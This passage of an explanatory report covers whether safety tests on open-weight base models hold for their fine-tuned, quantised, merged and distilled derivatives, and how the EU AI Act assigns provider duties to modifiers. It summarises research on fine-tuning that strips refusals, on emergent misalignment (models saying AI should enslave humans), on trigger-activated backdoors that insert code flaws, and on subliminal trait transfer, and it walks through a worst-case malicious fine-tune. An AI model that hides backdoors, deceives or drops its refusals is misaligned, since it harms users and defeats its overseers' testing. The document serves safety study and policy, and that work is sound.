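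Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, about eight months after the Stanford finding, without publicly explaining why. Other accounts soon hosted copies. The deletion also broke the link between the model's original page and the many derivatives that named it as their parent, which made those derivatives harder to find. A hub could avoid this by removing the weights but keeping a page that records the model's name, its hashes and the reason for removal.

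Military use of Llama is the clearest case in which knowing a model's origin made no difference. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, two of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. They had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-weight Llama model on 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a tool intended for gathering and processing intelligence. The researchers named the base model themselves, so nobody had to identify it by comparing weights or testing answers.

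Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It could not withdraw the weights, which had been circulating freely since 2023, and a lawsuit against a military institute in China would have been unlikely to succeed. Meta also played down the project, noting that 100,000 records is a tiny amount of data for a language model. That probably limited what ChatBIT could do, but another group could use more data and a better base model without publishing a paper.

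## Do a base model's safety tests still hold for its derivatives?

A base model's safety tests hold only in part for its derivatives. A safety test describes the exact weights tested, and every step in the example chain produces new weights. If company A tested I thoroughly before releasing it, the results apply to F, G, M and Q only where the later steps did not change the tested behaviour. How much still applies depends on what A tested for, because a short, harmless fine-tune can undo a model's refusals while leaving most of its knowledge in place.

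### What a child can inherit

Developers usually teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, after it has learned most of what it knows. When a hobbyist fine-tunes that model, the new version starts with the same refusals, but the hobbyist's training changes the weights that produce them.

F also starts with I's weaknesses. Two common ones are vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, and to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in a web page or document as if they came from its user. F may also inherit behaviour that somebody planted, such as a backdoor in B.

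Derivatives also inherit a base model's capabilities, including dangerous ones. A base model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still contain the knowledge needed for one, and a derivative that refuses less often will reveal more of it.

### Measurements on popular models

Chen and colleagues made the broadest measurements of real derivatives, running the same three tests on parent models and their derivatives on Hugging Face. The first test measured hallucination, meaning claims that a source text does not support, on 10,000 news passages. The second used 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard set, and the third used 4,900 prompt injections.

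For fine-tuning, they took the 100 most-downloaded pairs and kept the 75 in which both models came with a prompt template, the fixed format for a chat model's input. The table gives the median change in each failure rate from parent to child, with the range in brackets where they reported one. A change of 0.22 means 22 more attempts in every 100 succeeded.

| Kind of fine-tuning | Pairs | Hallucination | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
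|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.36) | 0.22 (0.16 to 0.36) |
| Adapter | 16 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
| Other or undocumented | 40 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

The rise in prompt injection after full fine-tuning is the clearest result, because it is large and every pair within the range changed in the same direction. The jailbreak medians mean little, because with 520 prompts, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about six points between two models. The top of the range matters more, because at least one popular child complied with harmful prompts far more often than its parent.

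The hallucination column is doubtful because the published formula counts faithful passages, so a high score should be good, but the paper describes a high score as bad. If the researchers used the published formula, full fine-tuning made hallucination worse.

The table can't show that adapters are inherently safer than full fine-tuning, because people may use the two methods for different jobs and on different data.

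The quantisation test compared four parent models with their 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies. The 4-bit and 8-bit copies mostly behaved like their parents. The paper contradicts itself about the 2-bit copies. Its introduction reports more jailbreaks, but its results section reports a sudden drop in jailbreaks, mainly in two very small models. Even if the drop is real, it might not mean the copies are safer, since a badly damaged model may fail to produce a usable answer.

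Chen and colleagues tested eight merges, though they name only seven of the merged models. On each measure, the merged models tended to score near their best or worst parent, and rarely near the average. One had almost the same hallucination rate as its worst parent, while two others came close to their best. Eight merges are too few to predict which parent M would resemble, but they show that M's maker can't assume it will score at the average of F and G.

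All of these models are popular, unlike most derivatives, which are hard to sample. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) began with about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models but evaluated only 14 models from two families, chosen partly because their pages were well documented.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Comparing real base models with their derivatives shows what changed but seldom why. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless data could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Later researchers have tried to establish when this happens.

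Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets and three random seeds (which set the random choices in training) for each combination. Each adapter run used only 1,600 examples. They then sent every model 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 fine-tunes, the share of requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, their threshold for "weakened" refusal.

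Most of the difference came from the kind of data. These are the results for the seven main models, all trained with adapters:

| Training data | Fine-tunes with weakened refusal | Typical rise in harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (coding instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
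| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 3 of 21 | A few points at most, but 23 to 35 in one model |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

If the hobbyist's medical questions resemble MedQA, F probably kept I's refusals. If they are conversational requests for advice with helpful replies, they are more like Alpaca, and F may have lost many of those refusals.

These were all adapters, so the small changes that Chen and colleagues measured in 16 popular adapters do not justify skipping a test. Full fine-tuning did more damage. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 0.7% of the harmful requests before further training, 34 to 59% after adapter training on the three instruction datasets, and 54 to 84% after full fine-tuning on them.

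The same training recipe can also give different results. Runs that differed only in their random seed were a median of 5 points apart, and some were as many as 26 points apart. A hobbyist who retrains F on the same data has therefore made a new model that needs its own test.

Other work makes the safe-looking rows less certain. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after adapter training on GSM8K, including in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which still refused harmful requests after training on the same data in Cao and colleagues' runs. The training settings or the tests may explain the difference. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly large swings in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Modifiers therefore shouldn't assume that a published result for similar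 data holds for their own model.

For each parent, Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the parent's probe worked as well as before when applied unchanged to its children, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in all 138. The signal weakened only at the last token before the answer, where the model starts to choose its reply. So the children still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but they refused less often.

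So one upstream result did carry over. Company A could publish its probe with I, and the maker of F might use it to flag harmful requests even if F had stopped refusing them. But the experiment covered only harmless fine-tuning, and the probe was less accurate on requests from sources outside its training data.

### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Besides weakening a model's refusal of harmful requests, fine-tuning can make it give misaligned answers to harmless ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without pointing them out. On a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AI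 should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

Three control experiments help to explain this. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, after training the model to obey harmful requests, or after training it on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content.

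A refusal test would probably miss the problem, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Other researchers also found misalignment rates of up to 40% after training models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. If the hobbyist trained F on medical answers from an unreliable source, F might become worse in many areas besides medicine.

Open models vary greatly in how easily this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 of them and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets, most of them unrelated to code. It scored the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour from 0 (no change from the parent) to 1 (the worst possible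 result). Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. After training on insecure code, Domingues and colleagues' models also gave essentially no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. Smaller open models seem to become misaligned after training on some of the other datasets, but not on that one. Qwen3.8-27B's near-perfect score may be lower with a different method, because the adapter changed the attention tables in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Each combination also had only one training run.

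Two fine-tunes can get the same score and still behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on the usual eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. A modifier who runs only those questions could miss that the model had become more deceptive.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it in five of seven cases by using an earlier saved copy that had learned at least 90% of the task. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-weight Qwen model through training and concluded that the effect was too entangled with learning the task for a simple fix. Early stopping also requires saving copies during training and testing each one.

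Upstream developers may be able to warn people in advance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a parent model's internal response to the test questions could help predict its child's alignment scores. Company A could also fine-tune model I on a few standard bad datasets and publish the results, which would be more useful to the hobbyist than another score for model I.

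### Planted behaviour

Safety tests are most likely to miss behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Betley and colleagues made models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. Merging does not reliably remove such backdoors either, and other researchers have built some designed to survive merging.

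Suppose B has a backdoor of this kind. Company A's tests on I look clean because nobody types the hidden phrase, and tests on F, G, M and Q would look clean for the same reason. Testing all five models would give no more information than testing one. Domingues and colleagues note that some attempted fixes for emergent misalignment similarly leave a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts.

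Once somebody discovers the phrase, testers can use a single prompt to check every descendant identified in the lineage records. If the phrase failed to trigger Q, that would be good evidence that Q doesn't respond to that phrase, but not evidence about other phrases.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation offers another route. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from its teacher by training on data that has no visible connection to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated it as follows:

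1. Instruct a model to love a particular animal or person. This is the teacher.
2. Have it continue thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. Throw out any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. This is the student.
5. Ask the student about its favourites, and compare it with a second student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

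In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a student whose teacher was instructed to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the comparison student. In a separate check on the panda lists, a simple classifier could barely tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Filtering the data for objectionable text would not have helped. However, the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers also named those animals less often than before.

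Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way as harmless animal preferences. Their theory and experiments suggested that this transfer required both models to start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this. It reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student for any of three animals.

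Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the condition directly with several versions of Pythia, a family of open research models, at 160 million weights. They counted students whose preference for the target animal was higher than that of every comparison student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median rise among those students |
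|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared origin, but it is far stronger with one. These models are tiny by current standards, and the last column excludes students that changed little.

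Subliminal learning may also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect rose and then fell as the adapter grew, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the system prompt it had trained on and in 13% without it. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia, so the title's claim looks wrong. The dependence on the system prompt is still a problem for testers, because a student could pass under one prompt and show the trait under another.

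In the example chain, the risky case is one sibling learning from another. Suppose the hobbyist who made F trained it partly on answers from G. Both models descend from I, and hidden traits pass most easily between models with a shared ancestor. F's `base_model` entry would normally name only I, not G. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that finds and blocks such traits without knowing in advance what they are. The experiments used only one model and one adapter size, and the method assumes that the trait appears in every task, so it might miss a backdoor.

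### Testing the worst child before release

A developer cannot test every future derivative, so it can try to build the worst one itself. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its two open gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker who could not train a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch but had skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it further for biology and, separately, for hacking, and compared the resulting models with OpenAI's closed model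 o3 and with other open models.

Testing only the released version of a model is not enough. On a set of written questions about biological threats, one released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but a modified version of it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

The modified model did worse than o3 on every biology test but one, where it was one point ahead. In tests by the outside organisation SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was also worse than o3 at hacking, and it scored zero on simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety group concluded that even the modified model fell short of "High" capability, the company's threshold for serious concern, and OpenAI released the weights.

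The experiment is much more informative than a refusal score, but it leaves several things out:

- **Stronger attackers.** Wallace and colleagues list their own small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.
- **Later attackers.** The weights remain public while training methods, data and teacher models improve. A result from August 2025 can't set a ceiling for 2027.
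- **Other changes and harms.** They modified the larger model for two dangers. They did not test merges, the smaller model or harms such as fraud.
- **Accidents.** The worst case doesn't show how often an ordinary fine-tune weakens refusals, which is what the hobbyist needs to know.

The comparison with other open models can also mislead. If each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release looks acceptable while the total risk grows. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

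In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues turn OpenAI's approach into general advice. They treat worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release, and say developers should consider all likely variants, including quantised, merged and distilled ones. They also set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't add controls after people have the weights. Staged release is another option. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last, so it could still change its mind during the earlier stages.

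### Can weights resist harmful retraining?

Some researchers are trying to make safeguards survive later training, so that a base model's test results would hold for longer. So far, safeguards that developers add after the main training have done this poorly. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences on four open models, and in all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release.

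Leaving hazardous material out of the original training data looks more durable, according to Tse and colleagues, because a modifier can't bring back what a model never learned. The filtering has to be thorough, though. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on its biology scores. A model can also still use dangerous information given in a prompt. For now, company A can reasonably make promises about what model I never learned, but not about what model F will refuse.

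### What a modifier can rely on

It is safer to assume that a base model's bad test results apply to its derivatives than to assume that its good ones do. If company A found that model I has dangerous knowledge or a known weakness, the hobbyist should assume that model F has it too until a test shows otherwise. But F needs its own refusal test even if A found that I refuses 99% of harmful requests.

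| Change | What the modifier can take from upstream | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Quantising to 8 or 4 bits | Most results, provisionally | Refusals, briefly; more if the model is very small |
| Quantising to 2 bits | Known flaws and dangerous capabilities | Everything that matters for the intended use |
| Adapter or fine-tune on a narrow task | Known flaws and dangerous capabilities | Refusals and prompt injection |
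| Fine-tune on general instructions, or on answers that may be wrong | Known flaws and dangerous capabilities | Refusals, prompt injection and behaviour on unrelated questions |
| Merge | Known flaws of every parent | Everything that matters, without assuming that the safest parent won |
| Training on another model's answers | Known flaws of the parent; traits of the teacher as a warning | Behaviour on unrelated questions, especially if teacher and student share a parent |
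| New tools, such as web access | Results for the model without tools | Prompt injection and dangerous capabilities |

The change in the last row doesn't alter the model's weights, but Tse and colleagues list new tools and agent abilities among the changes that should trigger a new test. The evidence in the first row comes from only four model families.

Two developers whom Chen and colleagues interviewed said that benchmark testing costs too much for most people who use models. That is true of a worst-case experiment like OpenAI's, but a refusal check is much smaller. The hobbyist could send the same 100 harmful requests to models I and F, with the same settings and the same judge. If model I answers one and model F answers eleven, F has a problem with refusals. If F answers none, that is weaker evidence that its refusals are sound, because it could still answer about 3% of such requests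 in the long run.

The hobbyist should run both models because small differences in set-up can shift a score by more than the fine-tuning did. They should then publish the result with the hashes of F's files, so that M's maker can check whether the result applies to the copy of F they downloaded.

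## When does EU law treat a modifier as a model's provider?

EU law almost certainly does not require the hobbyist to check whether F still refuses harmful requests. The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a model, and the European Commission treats a modifier as a provider only after a very large amount of further training. In the worked example below, the hobbyist would have to train on about 167,000 times as much text to count as a provider.

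The AI Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission addressed this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

### What providers have to do

A provider develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Uploading a model to a hub counts as placing it on the market, and the uploader is the provider, not the hub. The law also covers developers outside the EU. But it covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so someone who shares a model purely as a hobby may fall outside it.

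The rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which others can build into products. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The test has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

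The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this class, and the Commission can add others.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Same, but open-source | Systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
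| Give documentation to firms building the model into products | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
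| Report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

Safety testing appears only in the last column. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP when the guidelines came out. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement republished with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

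### The one-third test

The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since these are hard to measure, its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

Suppose company A trained B, which has eight billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. For large language models of the usual kind, the European Commission estimates training compute as

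C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, two to run the model forward and four to work out how to correct it.

- **Training B:** 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- **The line for modifiers:** a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- **Training F on 30 million tokens:** 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10⁶) = 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

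Training F took two millionths of the computation that training B did. The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time, the peak speed and the share of that speed used. With the Commission's figures for an NVIDIA H100 (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of it used), one chip would take about 49 minutes to train F and about 15 years to reach the threshold.

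B and F have the same number of weights, so P cancels out of the comparison and the threshold is a third of the original's training tokens, here five trillion. An adapter falls even further short because training it takes fewer operations per token.

An earlier draft set a lower, fixed line of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran in *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. For an eight-billion-weight model, that is roughly 62 billion tokens, and the final line is about 80 times higher. F would have been far below both lines.

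The test does not appear to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's online FAQ gave the same fraction in April, and in June the law firm CMS still treated the July 2025 guidelines as the rule in *General-purpose AI models*. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect in July, does not seem to have changed the test either, judging by the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). That summary dates the guidelines to 2026, which could suggest a new edition, but it gives the same 10²³ threshold, and the Commission's own document is dated 18 July 2025.

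### Who crosses the line

When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission thought few modifications would meet the threshold but expected the number to grow. Cursor's Composer 2 may already be above it. A Cursor employee said that its base, Kimi K2.5, accounts for only about a quarter of the computing power used to train it. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base did, or nine times the one-third threshold. The figure depends on what Cursor counted, since much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, which doesn't directly update the weights.

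A modifier that EU law treats as a provider takes on duties only for the modification. It must document its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint an EU representative.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The guidelines explicitly limit the duties on documentation, copyright and training data to the modification, but they don't state such a limit for these heavier duties. Whether Cursor has them would depend on whether Kimi K2.5 counts as a systemic-risk model.

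The compute test applies only to downstream actors, as the law firm Orrick points out in *EU Commission* (2025), so it does not cover a developer that modifies its own model. When company A fine-tunes its model B into I, the law treats I as a later stage of the same model. A must update its documentation even after a small change, while an outsider who did the same training would have no duties.

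### When the record is missing

A modifier may not know how much computation went into the original. If it can't estimate the figure either, the line becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the training compute | Line if not |
|---|---|---|
| B, trained with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| A systemic-risk model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

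A missing record therefore lowers the threshold, in B's case to about 700 billion tokens. Anyone planning heavy retraining thus has a reason to choose a well-documented parent. A missing record makes no difference to F.

The European Commission discusses only one modifier and one original model, so it is unclear how the test applies when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each added 20% of B's original training compute, the last model would have had 60% more than B, but no single company would have exceeded the threshold.

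The rules for merges are also unclear. To help decide whether a merged model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission includes the computation that trained all the merged weights. If the one-third test included it too, almost every merge would make somebody a provider. It seems more likely that M's maker counts only the computation used for merging, which is close to zero, as is the computation used to quantise M into Q. For distillation, the computation that trained the teacher doesn't count. The computation that generated the teacher's answers counts towards a systemic-risk total if the answers are not public, and this includes any answers that the developer discarded.

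If a customer fine-tunes a closed model through its owner's API, EU law may treat the owner, not the customer, as the modifier. The Commission suggests that control over the weights is an important factor in deciding who the modifier is. On that view, OpenAI rather than the researchers would have been responsible for the GPT-4o fine-tunes that showed emergent misalignment, at least if somebody had put them on the market.

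A firm can become the provider of a model without changing any weights. This happens when the firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU even though the model's developer, based outside the EU, has clearly ruled out any use there. The Commission then treats the firm as the provider of the whole model, not just of a modification.

### Small changes that matter

The test measures how much training the modifier did, but very little training can change a model's safety behaviour. Each adapter run that weakened Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals used only 1,600 examples. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, one pass through them is about a ten-millionth of B's training.

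The Commission set the line this high for several reasons. EU product law already treats only important changes as creating a new product. A modification above the line has probably used a lot of new data, which matters for the copyright and training-summary duties. A relative line also treats small and large models alike, because retraining a large model on the same text takes more computation. The Commission also says in its FAQ that most developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden. It acknowledges in the guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

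The one-third threshold is only indicative, so in principle a small fine-tune could still make somebody a provider. The Commission explicitly says that a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can be general-purpose, but it doesn't say that a modifier below one third can be a provider. Even under the broader principle, whoever modified F would probably be exempt. Losing its refusals doesn't make F more general or more capable, and an eight-billion-weight model trained with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP is far from the class of models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

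A large open-weight model is a harder case. Someone who strips the refusals from a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has arguably changed its systemic risk a great deal, with hardly any computation. The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original developer should be responsible for that change. The Commission gives duties to modifiers above the compute threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such large changes will do. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Commission also doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class, which makes sense if someone else can remove them.

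Developers of models the size of B have no such duty. Lowering the threshold would not help much. To cover F, it would have to fall to about a millionth of the original model's compute, which would also cover a large share of the hundreds of thousands of fine-tunes on Hugging Face. Their makers would then have to provide documentation and a copyright policy, but they still would not have to run a refusal test. The gap comes mainly from the limited duties the Act places on ordinary providers.

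The firm that sells Q may have separate duties because it is putting a finished AI system on the market, and medical uses can count as high-risk. Mayer Brown reports that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and to August 2028 for safety components of regulated products such as medical devices.

### What upstream providers must pass on

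Providers have to give firms that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. According to the European Commission, this includes:

- the intended tasks and the acceptable-use policy
- the architecture, the number of weights, and the formats of inputs and outputs
- instructions for use and the tools needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer selected it

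The provider's own evaluation results belong to a separate set of documents, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. A firm can therefore learn about a model's limitations without seeing the tests behind them. The provider's duty to share information is owed to people who build AI systems, so a hobbyist who only publishes another model may have no right to it.

If the firm selling Q asked company A for its documents, the documents would describe I as A released it. None of the people who made F, G, M and Q would be a provider, so nobody would have to tell the firm what changed after that release.

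If A released I as open source, it would not owe the firm those documents either. To qualify, A would have to publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, including capabilities and limitations, and charge nothing for access. It would also need a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model, such as MIT or Apache 2.0. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama 4's licence fails because it has a 700-million-user clause. Kimi K3's probably fails too, because some large businesses need a separate agreement.

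A licence can limit dangerous uses without being disqualified, but the limits must be proportionate, be based on objective criteria, and address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. It is hard to predict whether all 13 bans in the Open RAIL-M licence would meet these conditions, particularly the ban on medical advice.

### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), lets a developer rely partly on the assessment of an earlier model. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template by the independent evaluator METR, puts this rule under the heading "Similarly safe or safer models". An earlier version of the template had "Safely derived models", a phrase that seems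 to come from the code's third draft. The code's final appendix uses the newer wording and sets two tests, each of which applies to one systemic risk at a time.

The first test decides which earlier model can serve as a "safe reference model":

1. The model was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
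2. The developer has "sufficient visibility" into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The second decides whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer":

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
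3. No known difference between the two, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

The developer must allow a safety margin where its information is uncertain and justify its use of the rule in a report to the AI Office. In return, it can skip some duties, such as publishing a summary of that report and giving outside evaluators free access after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the developer can also skip outside evaluation before release. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment.

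The rule was designed for families of models from one company. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic training Haiku, Sonnet and Opus together and using a safety case for Opus, the largest, to cover the others.

A company building on somebody else's model will find the rule harder to use. Samwald and colleagues assume a company has enough visibility into the reference model only if it made that model or has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Downloading the weights alone may not be enough. A parent model released before July 2025 can be a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the code.

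The one-third test misses a fine-tune that keeps its parent's benchmark scores but loses its refusals. The third condition of the second test would catch it, because its safeguards differ from its parent's and it therefore shouldn't count as similarly safe. But that condition applies only to providers of systemic-risk models who follow the code, so a modifier below the one-third threshold, who is not a provider, never has to consider it.

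The code does address small modifications, through the original provider's duties. Safeguards must be robust enough under pressure, and "fine-tuning attacks" are one of the two examples given. They must also suit the way the provider releases the model. Evaluators must be as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. Providers should also tell downstream modifiers how to report serious incidents. An open release of a systemic-risk model therefore calls for something like the worst-case fine-tuning that OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

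### Enforcement since August 2026

The provider duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025, including common parent models such as Qwen2.5, have until August 2027 to comply.

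The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission has not published a list.

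Nothing made public about the requests appears to concern modified models. The closest is a warning in the guidelines that providers who don't follow the code may get more requests, including for details of modifications over a model's whole life. A company like Cursor could in principle receive such a request as a provider in its own right.

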